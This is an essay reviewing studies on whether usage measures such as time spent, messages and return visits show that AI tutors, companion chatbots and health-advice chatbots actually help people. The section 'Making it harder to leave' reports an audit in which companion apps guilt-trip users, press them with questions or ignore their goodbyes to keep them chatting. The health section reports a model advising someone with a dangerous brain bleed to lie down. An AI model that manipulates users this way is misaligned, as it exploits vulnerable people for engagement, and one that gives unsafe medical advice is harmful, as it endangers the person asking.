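*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2024) compared the two kinds of help directly. The results appeared in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025. According to PsyPost, the trial took place in fall 2023 at a large high school in Turkey, with nearly 1,000 students in about 50 ninth- to eleventh-grade classrooms. Each class had four 90-minute math sessions.

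Some classes practiced with a plain chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4, and others with a tutor version that gave hints without revealing the answer. A control group practiced without AI. Everyone then took an exam without AI on the same material. The table compares each AI group with the control group. KQED reported the percentages, and the standard deviations come from *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), which compares trials from 2023 to 2026.

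| Version | Practice problems solved | Exam score | Exam effect in standard deviations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain chatbot | +48% | −17% | −0.19 |
| Tutor with safeguards | +127% | No difference | −0.01 |

Students who used the plain chatbot scored clearly higher in practice than those who worked alone, but they learned less. The tutor version more than doubled the number of problems that students solved, yet they learned no more than the control group. A company that judged either version by practice scores would therefore have overestimated how much it helped students learn. Time spent would have been no better a guide, because every class had sessions of the same length.

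Asking the students would not have revealed the problem either. Knowledge at Wharton reports that those who used AI, even high achievers, were too optimistic about their learning. *Using AI could reduce exam scores by a fifth* (Zhang, 2026) describes a similar pattern among 26,000 Chinese students. The researchers suggest that AI gives students a deceptive sense of fluency because it makes tasks feel effortless. However, they compared users with non-users, and struggling students may be more likely to turn to AI.

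GPT-4 is an old model that made math mistakes current models would rarely make. A more accurate chatbot would mislead students less often, but it would also make copying its answers more rewarding, so the harm could now be smaller or larger. Newer models can teach. *StudentBench* (2026) randomly assigned people preparing for the GRE, a graduate admissions test, to an AI tutor, a human tutor or no tutor, and found equivalent gains from the AI and human tutors.

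It is unclear why the tutor version in Turkey produced no gain. Students may have lost interest once they realized it would not give them the answers.

### Tutors in ordinary classrooms

Trials reported in 2026 tested newer tutors over longer periods, with very different results. Google's *Teaching with Gemini* (2026) covers 1,763 students in 12 junior secondary schools in Sierra Leone. Within each school and grade, the researchers randomly chose half of the math classrooms to use Guided Learning, a feature of Google's assistant Gemini that mostly responds with questions. These classrooms used it in half their math lessons for eight weeks. Teachers set the goals and wrote the opening prompts, students worked in pairs on a shared device, and the class then discussed the material. The other classrooms kept their usual lessons, so the trial compared two ways of spending the same lesson time.

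Students in the Gemini classrooms scored 0.258 standard deviations higher at the end (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488), enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to the 60th. Google was evaluating its own product, but an outside firm wrote the tests and scored them without knowing which classrooms had used Gemini.

Students who started out stronger gained more. The trial's estimates imply a gain of about 0.45 standard deviations for a student who started one standard deviation above average, but only about 0.06 for a student who started one below. Teachers decided how much each class used Gemini, so strong and weak students in the same class had about the same number of hours with it. The researchers took those hours from attendance records. They could not link conversations to individual test scores because students shared tablets, so the trial doesn't show which kinds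 of use helped.

*One Click Away* (Oreopoulos and Low, 2026) reports a two-year trial with more detailed records, conducted in 18 Tennessee middle schools. Students who were behind in math already attended daily remedial sessions. Within each school, the researchers randomly chose one or two grades to spend these sessions on Khan Academy, a website with lessons and exercises, and its AI tutor, Khanmigo. The tutor asks guiding questions instead of giving answers. Other grades continued with their usual remedial work, which often included math software without a conversational tutor.

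The program raised scores by about 0.06 standard deviations over a school year, and by about 0.08 in the second year. Khanmigo probably contributed little, since the gains were similar to those in other studies of Khan Academy without AI. Nearly all students (96%) tried the tutor, but the median student sent it a message in only 17% of the exercise sessions where they made a mistake. About one in seven messages contained a mathematical question or a step of reasoning. Most messages were bare answers to Khanmigo's questions or clicks on suggested prompts, and 9% were off-task, including requests for jokes and raps. Khan Academy's founder, Sal Khan, told Chalkbeat that the tutor had been a "non-event" for most students.

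In January 2026, Khan Academy set Khanmigo to open by default on the exercise page. Oreopoulos and Low detected no change in how often students wrote to it.

They also checked which measures of use predicted higher scores among students in the program, after allowing for earlier scores:

- Each extra skill that a student mastered per week went with a score 0.015 standard deviations higher at the end of the term.
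- Each extra weekly conversation with Khanmigo went with a gain of 0.006, but this disappeared once the researchers took mastered skills into account.
- Extra minutes predicted nothing further once they had accounted for both skills and conversations.

Minutes still matter if they help a student master something. Students in the program mastered an average of 2.9 skills a week, and 2.9 times 0.015 is 0.044, close to the program's measured effect of 0.040 per term. The agreement may be partly luck, since nobody randomly assigned students to master more skills, and students who master many probably differ in other ways. But earlier research on Khan Academy that Oreopoulos and Low cite also suggests that mastery matters. An hour of practice was worth 0.0047 standard deviations on average, and 0.0086 in classrooms that efficiently turned practice into mastered skills.

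An AI tutor appeared to harm student performance at the University of Maryland. In *The Effects of Access to a Course-Integrated AI Tutor on Student Performance*, Liu, Sweet and colleagues randomly assigned 30 instructors, who had 2,379 students in total, to teach with or without the university's AI tutor. The tutor ran on GPT-4o and drew on course materials that instructors selected. Among sections of the same course, final grades were 0.37 standard deviations lower in those with access to the tutor. Students with access also took part less in online quizzes, assignments and discussions, by 0.90 standard deviations.

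Most requests to the tutor (73.8%) were for information, explanations or solutions, and only 0.7% were for feedback on the student's own work. This is consistent with students using the tutor instead of studying, but such use can't easily explain the size of the effect. Palmer (2026), in *Maryland AI Research Raised More Questions Than Answers*, reports that just 15% of students in the study used the tutor. If half of the students had access, about 30% of those with access used it. For use alone to lower the average grade of students with access by 0.37 standard deviations, users would have had to lose an average of about 1.2 standard deviations, enough to move a typical student from the 50th percentile to about the 11th.

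Other factors probably contributed. Instructors with the tutor may have set fewer online activities, which would reduce participation even among students who never opened it. With only 30 instructors, chance differences in teaching or grading could also be large. The trial gives reason for caution about adding a tutor to a course, but it doesn't show that asking the tutor more questions lowers a student's grade.

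Other university trials found benefits. *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026) measured learning mostly with supervised paper exams and found a gain of 0.32 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.59). The instructors designed their own ways of using AI, so the result averages over many different tools.

### The recommended dose

When learning software produces disappointing results, the companies that sell it often point to the students who used it as much as recommended, who usually do better than the rest. *Same researcher, opposite results* (Barshay, 2026) explains that typically only about 5% of students use such software as directed, which education researchers call the "five-percent problem".

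Suppose 5 students in a class of 100 use the software for the recommended time. It raises their scores by 0.05 standard deviations, but they are keen students who would have scored 0.20 higher than their classmates even without it. They will therefore score 0.25 higher than everyone else, a difference five times the true effect. If the school gets the whole class to use the software as directed, the average will rise by about 0.05.

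Barshay describes a recent example from Arizona, where 6,000 middle schoolers had access to Goblins, a math website with an AI tutor. Students who solved at least two problems a week scored 0.11 standard deviations higher than similar students who used it less or not at all. Half the students reached that level, a high share for learning software, perhaps because teachers assigned the problems. Only 6% used it for half an hour a week, a more common recommendation. Barshay points out that the study can't separate the effect of Goblins from that of students' motivation.

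The Tennessee trial is a fairer test of the recommended amount of practice. Because the sessions were compulsory, students in the program averaged about 30 minutes a week, roughly what Khan Academy recommends, and the trial compared everyone in the chosen grades with everyone in the others. The gain of 0.06 to 0.08 a year is smaller than the difference for just two Goblins problems a week. The products and students differ, but the smaller gain is consistent with motivation accounting for part of the Goblins result.

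Even randomized trials can overstate the benefit for students who used a tool for a set number of hours. Google reports that 12 hours of Guided Learning raised scores by 0.380 standard deviations. The average effect in the Gemini classrooms was 0.258, and 69% of students there reached 12 hours. Dividing 0.258 by 0.69 gives 0.37, so the reported figure is essentially the average effect attributed entirely to those students. It is too high if students with 8 or 10 hours also learned something. Likewise, the reported gain of 0.016 per hour is the average effect spread over the hours that students used Gemini, so it doesn't show that the twentieth hour helped as much as the second.

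In *What I found compelling in a new randomized trial of Khan Academy*, Khan prefers an estimate of 0.14 for a full year of participation over the Tennessee trial's average effect. That estimate also attributes the whole gain to participants, here the students who were still in the remedial program. Many others had left because their math had improved. If those who left kept some of what they had learned, 0.14 is an upper limit.

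Changing how much students practice would give more direct evidence of whether extra time helps. In *Teaching Teachers To Use Computer Assisted Learning*, Oreopoulos used a setting where students ended up with different teachers almost at random. Scores rose in classrooms whose teachers arranged enough practice, and he recommends at least an hour a week. But teachers who arrange this may also be better organized in general, so practice may not explain all of the improvement.

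Trials can also raise use by giving students more support. The National Student Support Accelerator's *Even With Human Help, Kids Need Motivation to Use AI Tutors* describes trials in which 355 children in grades 1 to 5 used an AI reading tutor either alone or with a human tutor who encouraged them. The Overdeck Family Foundation reports that human support increased engagement but produced no measurable gain in reading. It suggests that students still used the tutor too little to benefit. That may be right, but the result would look the same if the software taught very little no matter how much students used it. A company that blames low use for poor results should say in advance how much use would be enough, then run a trial in which most students reach that amount.

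### More learning in less time

Better teaching should allow a student to learn the same material faster. Kestin and colleagues found this in a Harvard physics course (*AI Tutoring Outperforms In-Class Active Learning*, 2025). According to the Harvard Gazette (2024), 194 students took part, and the instructors had written detailed instructions for the AI tutor for each lesson. Each student learned one topic with the tutor and another in a class built around group work, in random order.

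Students with the tutor spent a median of 49 minutes on a lesson, compared with about 60 in class, and their median score on the test afterwards was 4.5 instead of 3.5. They improved on their starting scores by roughly twice as much, and they felt more engaged. Choosing the format that took more time would have meant choosing the class, where students learned less. But the test came immediately after each lesson, so it doesn't show how much students remembered a month later, and Harvard students may need less help to use a tutor well than struggling middle schoolers do.

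Shorter study time isn't reliably a good sign either. FutureEd discusses *Faster Completion, Less Learning*, a June 2026 working paper whose title describes what can happen when students let AI do their thinking. *Does AI Change How Students Learn?* reports a semester-long classroom experiment in which students with AI spent less time studying outside class, got similar grades and rated the course more highly. Saving time without losing marks is a benefit, but the higher ratings were not a sign of more learning. A usage log would show less time in both cases, whether or not students had learned less.

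### Which measures of use carry information

The number of skills a student masters is the best predictor in the Tennessee data, but a designer can raise that number without teaching more. Oreopoulos, Liut and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Making AI Tutoring Productive* with more than 6,000 middle schoolers on NUMI, a math practice platform. They randomly gave some students an AI tutor and, separately, required some to answer three questions in a row correctly before moving on. A week later, everyone took a short test.

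In the first exercise, the three-in-a-row rule made students complete 4.62 more questions, of which only 1.23 were correct. It raised the share of students who answered three in a row correctly by 28.7 percentage points. But the rule alone did not clearly improve results on the later test.

One reason may be that a persistent student can reach such a target partly by luck. A student who learns nothing and has an even chance of getting each question right will need 14 questions, on average, to get three in a row. One who gets 80% right will need about five. If the platform records only that both students mastered the skill, it loses the information in the number of attempts. The difficulty of the problems matters too. The Hechinger Report describes an after-school programming course in which all students had the same AI tutor, but those who got problems matched to their level did better on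 the final exam than those who got a fixed sequence.

What students do after a mistake looks like a more promising sign of learning. With NUMI's tutor, students completed about one fewer question in the first exercise and spent longer on each, but they were more likely to get the next attempt right after an error. Among students who also had to answer three questions in a row correctly, the tutor raised scores a week later by about three percentage points on material from the first exercise and made essentially no difference on similar material they had not practiced. The gain was only marginally significant, but if it is real, counting completed questions would not have revealed it.

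Trying a problem before asking for help is probably a good sign when students do it by choice. Oreopoulos and colleagues cite research on programming classes in which students who asked an AI for explanations tended to learn more, while those who asked for solutions did not. Forcing students to wait for help may not benefit them, though. Fischer, Rau and Rilke (2025), in *AI Tutoring Enhances Student Learning Without Crowding Out Reading Effort*, let some of their 334 university students use a tutor only after a period of independent reading and gave others unrestricted access. Access to a tutor raised exam scores by 0.23 standard deviations overall, and students with unrestricted access scored 0.21 standard deviations higher than those with restricted access. Reading first isn't the same as attempting a problem first, but the result suggests that asking for help early isn't always laziness.

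Total messages, total minutes and scores earned with help are poor measures of learning by themselves. A question about perpendicular lines and a request for a joke each count as one message. Measures of message content, such as the share in which students explain a step or ask for feedback on their own work, should be more useful, but researchers still need to check them against individual test results.

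Returning on several days should be a better sign of learning than one long session, because people generally remember more when they spread out their study. But none of these trials tested return visits separately, and a student may come back every evening only to copy answers. A company can learn much more from a return visit if it begins with a problem like last week's and the tutor stays off until the student has tried it. The student's answer is then a small delayed test of what they can do alone.

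## Do people who talk more to AI companions fare better?

Unlike a student who no longer needs a tutor after learning algebra, people need company all their lives. If someone talks to the same chatbot every evening for a year, a usage log doesn't show whether they are getting exactly what they want from it, have come to depend on it, or have nobody else to talk to.

A *companion chatbot* is a conversational AI product that people use mainly for company, friendship or romance. Examples include Replika and Character.AI, where users chat with characters that other users have written, including friends, lovers and mentors. People also turn to general-purpose assistants for company. *AI Companions* (Linthicum et al., 2026), a report on a workshop that Stanford University organized with Anthropic, calls companionship "a mode of use, not only a product category". *Neural steering vectors reveal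 dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson et al., 2025) reports a survey of 2,028 UK adults, 33% of whom had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year. Far more of them had used general-purpose AI such as ChatGPT (68%) than a product designed for companionship (5%).

Comparing heavy users with light users is especially misleading here, because loneliness is both a reason to use a companion and the outcome researchers most often measure. Suppose Carla rates her loneliness at 8 out of 10, talks to a companion for an hour a day, and is at 7 a month later. Dev starts at 4, talks to one for five minutes a day, and stays at 4. Carla is still three points lonelier than Dev, so a survey at the end of the month would make heavy use look harmful, although only she benefited. Conversely, a company that judged success by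 time spent would count Carla's hour a day as a success even if her loneliness had risen to 9.

### Relief after a conversation

Talking to an AI companion seems to make people feel less lonely for a while. In one study in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), De Freitas and colleagues found that it reduced loneliness about as much as interacting with another person did, while watching YouTube videos or doing nothing did not reduce it. People also got more relief than they had expected.

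Asking people how lonely they are both before and after a conversation might prompt them to report an improvement, so the researchers ran another study in which they asked only afterwards. The companion still appeared to help. The relief seemed to come mainly from feeling heard, which explained more of it than the chatbot's performance did.

The human in this kind of comparison sets a fairly low standard. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on the subject, reports that a companion relieved loneliness as much as a stranger did, and more than activities including journaling and talking to a task-based AI assistant.

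De Freitas and colleagues also followed people who used a companion for a week. Loneliness fell most on the first day and by smaller, steady amounts on later days. The first conversation is therefore probably worth more than the seventh, though counting days of use gives them equal weight. The later conversations may still be worth having if people would become as lonely as before without them.

Over a longer period, a human may relieve loneliness better than a chatbot. In a preregistered study by Li, Folk and colleagues, texting daily with a randomly assigned human peer was better for loneliness than texting daily with a highly supportive chatbot (beSpacific, *Texting a Random Stranger Better for Loneliness Than Talking to a Chatbot*). The comparison may have favored the humans. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* notes that the people who texted each other had met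 briefly in person beforehand, and that the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations.

The value of an hour with an AI companion therefore depends heavily on what the user would otherwise do, which may be watching videos alone or texting a friend. In the texting study, researchers found participants a willing peer to text. Most lonely people don't get that help, so many users have a worse human alternative than the participants did.

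### A month with a chatbot

Relief after one conversation doesn't show whether people are better off after many. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025), a collaboration between MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues gave 981 people a chatbot to use for four weeks. They randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice, and to personal, non-personal or open-ended conversations. They measured loneliness, social interaction with real people, emotional dependence on AI and problematic use of it.

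None of these assignments had a significant effect. Because everyone had a chatbot, the trial can't show whether having one helps or harms people. Participants averaged about five minutes a day, so the results suggest that an engaging voice or a personal topic makes little difference at low levels of use.

Participants who used the chatbot more had consistently worse outcomes, whatever their assigned condition. This compares people who chose different amounts of use, so random assignment doesn't strengthen it. Adjusting for how lonely people were at the start helps, but it doesn't account for changes during the month. Someone whose relationship ends in the second week may become lonelier and talk to the chatbot more, even if the chatbot is helping. Fang and colleagues also found more dependence and problematic use among people who trusted the chatbot and felt socially drawn to it, but that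 trust and attraction could be a cause or a consequence of heavy use.

Fang and colleagues did not randomly assign people to different amounts of use, so their trial does not show whether extra time with a chatbot makes people lonelier. A direct test would assign some people to talk for 10 minutes a day and others for 40.

### Wanting and liking

Psychologists distinguish *liking*, the pleasure someone gets from an experience, from *wanting*, the drive to seek it out or continue it. The two usually go together, but a smoker may crave cigarettes that they hardly enjoy any more. Return visits mainly reflect wanting and ratings after a conversation mainly reflect liking, but a person can both want and like something without being better off for it.

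Kirk and colleagues tested whether the two diverge when an AI tries to form a relationship with its user. They used a *steering vector*, a pattern of numbers that researchers add to a language model's internal activity to strengthen a trait or subtract to weaken it, to make five versions of Llama-3.1-70B. These ranged from cold and formal to very warm. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotions, claimed experiences of their own and gradually disclosed more about themselves.

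The 2,028 adults each talked to one version for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers randomly chose the version, whether people discussed personal matters or UK policy, and whether the chatbot could draw on their earlier conversations. The table compares the warmer, "relationship-seeking" versions with the colder ones. Differences are in points on 0-to-100 scales, except the two health measures, which are in standard deviations.

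| Outcome | Effect of warmer versions | Course over the month |
| --- | --- | --- |
| How engaging the AI was | +7.4 | Advantage shrank from 11 points to 4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) | Gap stayed about the same |
| Feeling understood | +10.3 | Fell for everyone, faster with warmer versions |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 | Rose for everyone, faster with warmer versions |
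| Intention to seek AI companionship | +5.8 | Measured at the start and end |
| Emotional health | 0.00 (−0.05 to 0.05) | Measured at the start and end |
| Social health | +0.04 (−0.02 to 0.10) | Measured at the start and end |

People who talked to the warmer versions found them less engaging as the weeks passed, but became sadder about conversations ending. Immediately after each conversation, they felt about 2.5 points better than people who talked to the colder versions, but this advantage faded too. After a month, the warmth had produced no detectable gain in health. The interval for emotional health is narrow enough that a benefit as large as the one from leaving Facebook in 2020 is unlikely.

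Sadness at the end of a conversation is an imperfect measure of wanting, because people are also sad when other good things end. Most of the rise came in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access. Kirk and colleagues acknowledge that excitement also fades in healthy human relationships while attachment grows. They argue that this case differs because people also felt less and less understood.

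In a separate behavioral test at the end of the study, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the AI, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were about twice those of people who had talked to it only once. But the researchers had not randomly assigned people to one conversation or a month of them, and the warmer versions as a group did not produce significantly more goodbyes than the colder ones.

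Kirk and colleagues also classified people by how much they liked and wanted the AI over time, and 23% came to want it more while liking it less. This is not evidence that nearly a quarter of users were becoming dependent, because a group of this size could arise by chance. About 59% of people liked the AI more over time and about 68% wanted it more, so if the two trends were unrelated, 28% would want it more while liking it less.

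The randomized comparison is more informative. For every 23 people who talked to a warmer version instead of a colder one, about one more showed the pattern. When warmth was combined with personal topics, it was one more for every 11. The evidence for the first figure is modest, since it comes from a one-sided test for increased risk with a p-value of 0.025.

The topic of conversation also mattered for emotional health. At the end of the month, people who discussed personal matters scored 0.06 standard deviations lower than those who discussed policy. Compared with people who had talked to the AI only once, the policy group did better and the personal group did about the same. Kirk and colleagues therefore suspect that the personal group missed a benefit more than it suffered direct harm, although that comparison was not randomised. People might also have liked learning about policy, in which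 case the result is weak evidence about companionship.

For a company, the most important result may be that the warmer versions' advantage in engagement shrank over time. A one-day test would have shown an 11-point advantage, nearly three times what remained after 20 sessions. Training on ratings of single conversations would reward the same short-lived appeal. A moderately warm version was the most engaging and produced the most attachment, while the warmest put people off. The researchers estimate that the median model released in 2025 was a little over halfway from neutral to that moderate level.

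The trial can't show whether wanting would have led to heavier use, because participants had a fixed schedule of short conversations, while people at home can talk for as long as they like. The model was also much smaller than the leading ones.

### Loneliness and use over a year

Researchers can question the same people repeatedly to see whether loneliness or chatbot use comes first. In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Folk and Dunn (2026) surveyed adults in the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada and Australia four times over 12 months. There were 2,149 participants, according to PsyPost's *Turning to chatbots when lonely may exacerbate feelings of loneliness, study finds*.

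Folk and Dunn's results depended on how they measured loneliness. With a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for social purposes predicted increased loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, feeling less connected predicted more chatbot use later, but chatbot use did not significantly predict changes in connection.

Both results could be true. A single question about isolation may pick up changes in feeling that a broader measure misses, since the broader measure partly reflects friendships that don't change much in a few months. But a single question is also noisier, and a relationship that appears on only one measure needs confirming in another study. Folk and Dunn suggest that easy conversations with AI may crowd out more rewarding ones with people. But they did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, and a bad month could raise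 both chatbot use and loneliness. The Association for Psychological Science's *Chatbots Are Like Potato Chips* describes the study as exploratory.

Even if people who use chatbots more fare worse only because lonely people seek company, and chatbots do no harm at all, a rise in someone's use would still be a sign that they are doing worse. A company could reasonably check on that person, but it would have no grounds to think that cutting their use would help, and even less reason to treat the extra time as a good result.

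### What people confide

How much people talk to AI companions may matter less than why they talk and what they talk about. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Rise of AI Companions*, surveyed 1,131 US adults who used Character.AI, and 237 of them shared chat histories containing 464,687 messages. The study appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026 as *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being*.

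People often use chatbots for company without giving that as their main reason. Only 11.8% of participants chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described their relationship with a chatbot in terms such as "friend" or "romantic partner". Of those who shared their chats, 92.9% had at least one that the researchers classified as companionship. A company that sorts users by the reason they give at sign-up would miss much of this use.

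Overall, people who used chatbots more intensely reported higher well-being, as measured by questions about life satisfaction, mood, loneliness, support and belonging. People who came mainly for companionship reported lower well-being than others who used the chatbots equally intensely. "Intensity" here is a questionnaire score that covers more than time, including whether use is part of a daily routine and whether people feel proud of it. The score therefore partly reflects how favorably people view their use, which a log of minutes doesn't measure.

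Zhang and colleagues then tested whether intensity and self-disclosure, the willingness to share personal information, were associated with well-being differently for companionship users. The next table shows sums of the coefficients in their models. Each figure is the difference in well-being score associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in intensity or self-disclosure.

| Group | More intense use | More self-disclosure |
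| --- | --- | --- |
| Came mainly for companionship | −0.01 | −0.30 |
| Came mainly for something else | +0.30 | +0.08 |
| Described a companion-like relationship | +0.30 | −0.01 |
| Did not describe one | +0.29 | +0.10 |

Among people who used chatbots mainly for companionship, more intense use was not associated with well-being, but confiding more was associated with clearly lower well-being. Among the larger group who described a companion-like relationship, more intense use was associated with higher well-being, and confiding had almost no association with it. The widely reported link between confiding and lower well-being therefore depends on how one defines a companionship user. It also rests on only about 130 people, the 11.8% who named companionship as their main purpose.

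Confiding in a friend is usually associated with closeness and better well-being, so it is surprising that confiding in a chatbot is associated with lower well-being. One explanation is that a chatbot has no life of its own to share in return. Another is that people reveal more when they are in trouble. In the shared chats, 60.8% of high-disclosure conversations involved emotional distress and 18% involved suicidal thoughts. A survey at one point in time can't separate these explanations. Whichever is right, a company should not take long, intimate conversations as a sign that its users are doing well.

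Zhang and colleagues also asked whether AI companions make up for a lack of friends. People with smaller social networks were more likely to come for companionship, but the link between a small network and lower well-being was no weaker among those who did. Stanford HAI's *AI Companions May Worsen Loneliness for Vulnerable Users, Stanford Study Finds* reports that intense use went with poor well-being among people with small networks. The paper's coefficients show the opposite. A one-standard-deviation increase in intensity went with about 0.36 more well-being for people whose networks were one standard deviation smaller than average, and about 0.14 more for people whose networks were one standard deviation larger. Neither figure shows that chatbots changed anyone's well-being.

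### Making it harder to leave

A company can lengthen conversations without improving them if its chatbot discourages people from leaving. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025), De Freitas and colleagues tested whether companion apps do this. They had a language model play a user on apps including PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI. After the companion's fourth reply, the simulated user said goodbye with a message such as "I think I'll log off now." The researchers collected 200 responses to these farewells from each app and checked them for emotional manipulation.

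Some companions implied that the user was hurting them by leaving. Others pressed the user with questions or ignored the goodbye. Harvard's D3 research institute reports that all five major platforms in the audit used such tactics, and that some responses suggested the user was not free to leave.

This audit used simulated users, so it shows how the apps behave but not how much longer real people stay. The timing is still informative, because a goodbye is about as clear a sign as a user can give that the reflective self in Kleinberg and colleagues' model wants to stop.

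An AI companion can say goodbye warmly without being manipulative. In the trial by Kirk and colleagues, 15.8% of participants who said goodbye to the coldest version felt worse afterwards, compared with 2% to 3.5% for the other versions. A person who mentions suicide and then signs off abruptly may also need to be asked a question before they go. The response becomes a problem when it serves to prolong the session rather than to help the person leaving.

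The audit doesn't show why companions behave this way. A chatbot that plays a lover may simply imitate lovers in fiction, who often beg each other to stay. But training for engagement could encourage the same behavior. In 2023, Chai Research, which has a companion app, published a paper on developing chatbots that hold longer conversations and retain more users. Training on conversation length can reward a chatbot for resisting goodbyes, just as training on hearts led Meta's assistant to say goodbye too often.

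Attachment can also keep people using a product that has become worse. *Chatbot attachment issues* (Boles, 2026) reports on a study in which some users grieved when an update changed their AI companion's personality. Someone who dislikes a new version of a music app can move their playlists to another app, but a person attached to one companion may see no replacement and may stay in the hope that the old personality will return. Retention after an update is therefore weaker evidence of satisfaction for companions than for most products, and even a brief A/B test of a new personality may distress the people in it.

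### Help, habit and addiction

Many users report that AI companions help them, some with serious problems. *Psychologists challenge a common assumption about how people get attached to AI* (Dolan, 2026) describes a survey of students who used Replika. About 90% said they were lonely, and 90% felt that the chatbot gave them moderate to high social support. Some described therapeutic relief, though their reports don't establish whether chatbots can treat symptoms.

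The survey has no comparison group, and students who got nothing from Replika had probably stopped using it. Their answers are still worth taking seriously. If benefit means that users approve of their use on reflection, the answers are the most direct evidence there is. A housebound person who has talked to an AI companion for years and is glad of it may be right about their own life, even if their score on a loneliness scale hasn't changed.

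Other evidence suggests that AI companions can both help and harm the same group of people. *Mental health impacts of AI companions* (2026) combined an analysis of social media posts with 18 interviews. In the posts, companion use was associated with more expression of grief and more attention to relationships, but also with more language about loneliness, depression and suicidal thoughts. Interviewees valued having their feelings validated and rehearsing social situations. The paper also identifies risks of relying too much on a companion and withdrawing from other people.

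Whether heavy use amounts to addiction is disputed. UBC News' *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) reports research led by Karen Shen, a doctoral student at the University of British Columbia, in which some people showed addictive patterns of chatbot use that affected their daily lives. The research suggests that the problem arises partly because chatbots grant almost any request instantly and with little effort, and that their design may be partly responsible.

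Onour Impram, Attila Szabo and colleagues reviewed 12 studies of robots and chatbots and found that the evidence did not establish a distinct behavioral addiction, Dolan reported in December 2026. By the reviewers' standard, problematic use involves losing control, letting the activity crowd out other priorities, or continuing despite real harm, so someone can use a chatbot often and rely on it for comfort without their use being problematic.

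They apply an equally strict test to attachment. In classic attachment theory, a person wants to stay close to an attachment figure, turns to it in distress, uses it as a secure base from which to explore the world, and suffers when separated from it. Missing a chatbot meets only the last condition. By that standard, the sadness that Kirk and colleagues measured does not prove full attachment, and certainly not addiction.

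The review is not exhaustive, and the researchers had to reconstruct part of their work because the detailed records of their original search had not survived. Its twelve studies cover such different technologies that they could easily miss a disorder that affects a small share of users. The lack of proof is a good reason not to call an ordinary heavy user an addict, but it doesn't show that every heavy user is fine.

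A companion can leave someone worse off without addiction if it takes up time that would have done them more good with other people. This is why Fang and colleagues measured social interaction with real people as well as loneliness. Participants in the Stanford workshop disagreed about how much intimacy companions should foster among adults, but Linthicum and colleagues report a recurring theme that companions should be practice for human relationships and not replace them. Not every user wants that or has the opportunity. For those who do, the best outcome may be that they join a choir, make friends there and open the app twice a week instead of every night, even though a company that tracks retention would record this as a decline.

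## Does engagement show that health advice or support is working?

Using a product less can also be a good result for someone who asks an AI about their health. A person with a rash wants to know what to do about it and then stop thinking about it. But treatment for depression usually takes weeks of effort, so someone who leaves after two days has probably missed most of it. A short visit to the same app can therefore be a success or a failure, depending on what the person needs.

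People benefit from one-off advice mostly by deciding correctly whether to look after themselves at home, see a doctor or go to an emergency room. They benefit from a program of treatment or support when their symptoms or daily life improve and stay improved.

### Good answers, poor decisions

The most direct test of one-off advice is *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right level of care for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions a person ought to consider. The researchers asked 1,298 UK adults to imagine themselves in one or two scenarios. They randomly assigned participants to use either one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search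 engine or a trusted website.

| Who answered | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models alone, with the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People without a model chose the right level of care about as often as people with one. The group without a model had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition.

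The advice failed at two points. Models suggested a relevant condition in only about 69% of conversations, mainly because participants didn't mention all the symptoms in the full scenario. Participants then left many of the correct suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33, of which 38.7% were correct, so they were only slightly better than chance at picking out the correct suggestions.

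Bean and colleagues also read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16, the person's first message left out necessary information, and in seven of those the person mentioned more symptoms later. In two other conversations, the model was right at first but added wrong suggestions after the person gave more details. So extra messages helped some people and misled others. Two participants described a subarachnoid hemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. The model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Someone who saw only the number of messages or minutes in each conversation could not tell which person got the dangerous advice.

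The trial took place between August and October 2024, and current models are far more capable. They may ask better questions and explain their answers more clearly, but higher scores on medical exams don't show that. In the trial, a model's exam performance was largely unrelated to how well people did when using it. Tests in which another language model played the patient also predicted the results with real people poorly. The participants were not ill, and someone who is frightened or in pain may describe their symptoms more carefully or less carefully than they did.

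### When a longer conversation is better

If people leave out important symptoms, a chatbot can ask about them. Breda, Yousif and colleagues (2026) tested this in *SymptomAI* with 13,917 Fitbit app users who had symptoms to discuss. They randomly assigned each user to one of five Google chatbots built on Gemini models. One let the user lead the conversation, as most consumer assistants do. The other four asked follow-up questions, either the standard ones doctors learn in training or questions the model chose.

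Each chatbot produced a list of possible diagnoses, which the researchers compared with the diagnoses participants said they had received from a health professional. A list counted as accurate if one of its first five entries was right. The four interviewing chatbots were, on average, about 28% more accurate than the one that let users lead. In a separate comparison of 517 cases, the chatbots' lists were also more accurate than lists doctors wrote from the same transcripts, although those doctors could not ask their own questions.

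People seem willing to spend extra time answering questions before they get health advice. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (Webster, Virmani and colleagues, 2025) reports four small Google studies, with 163 participants in total, in which people valued an AI that first asked about their circumstances, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. A company that tried to make health conversations as short as possible would remove some of the questions that make the advice accurate.

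However, Breda and colleagues scored the chatbot's list, not what the person did next. Many participants in the earlier trial went wrong at that step. Someone can read a list that contains the right diagnosis and still worry about the wrong one or decide to wait.

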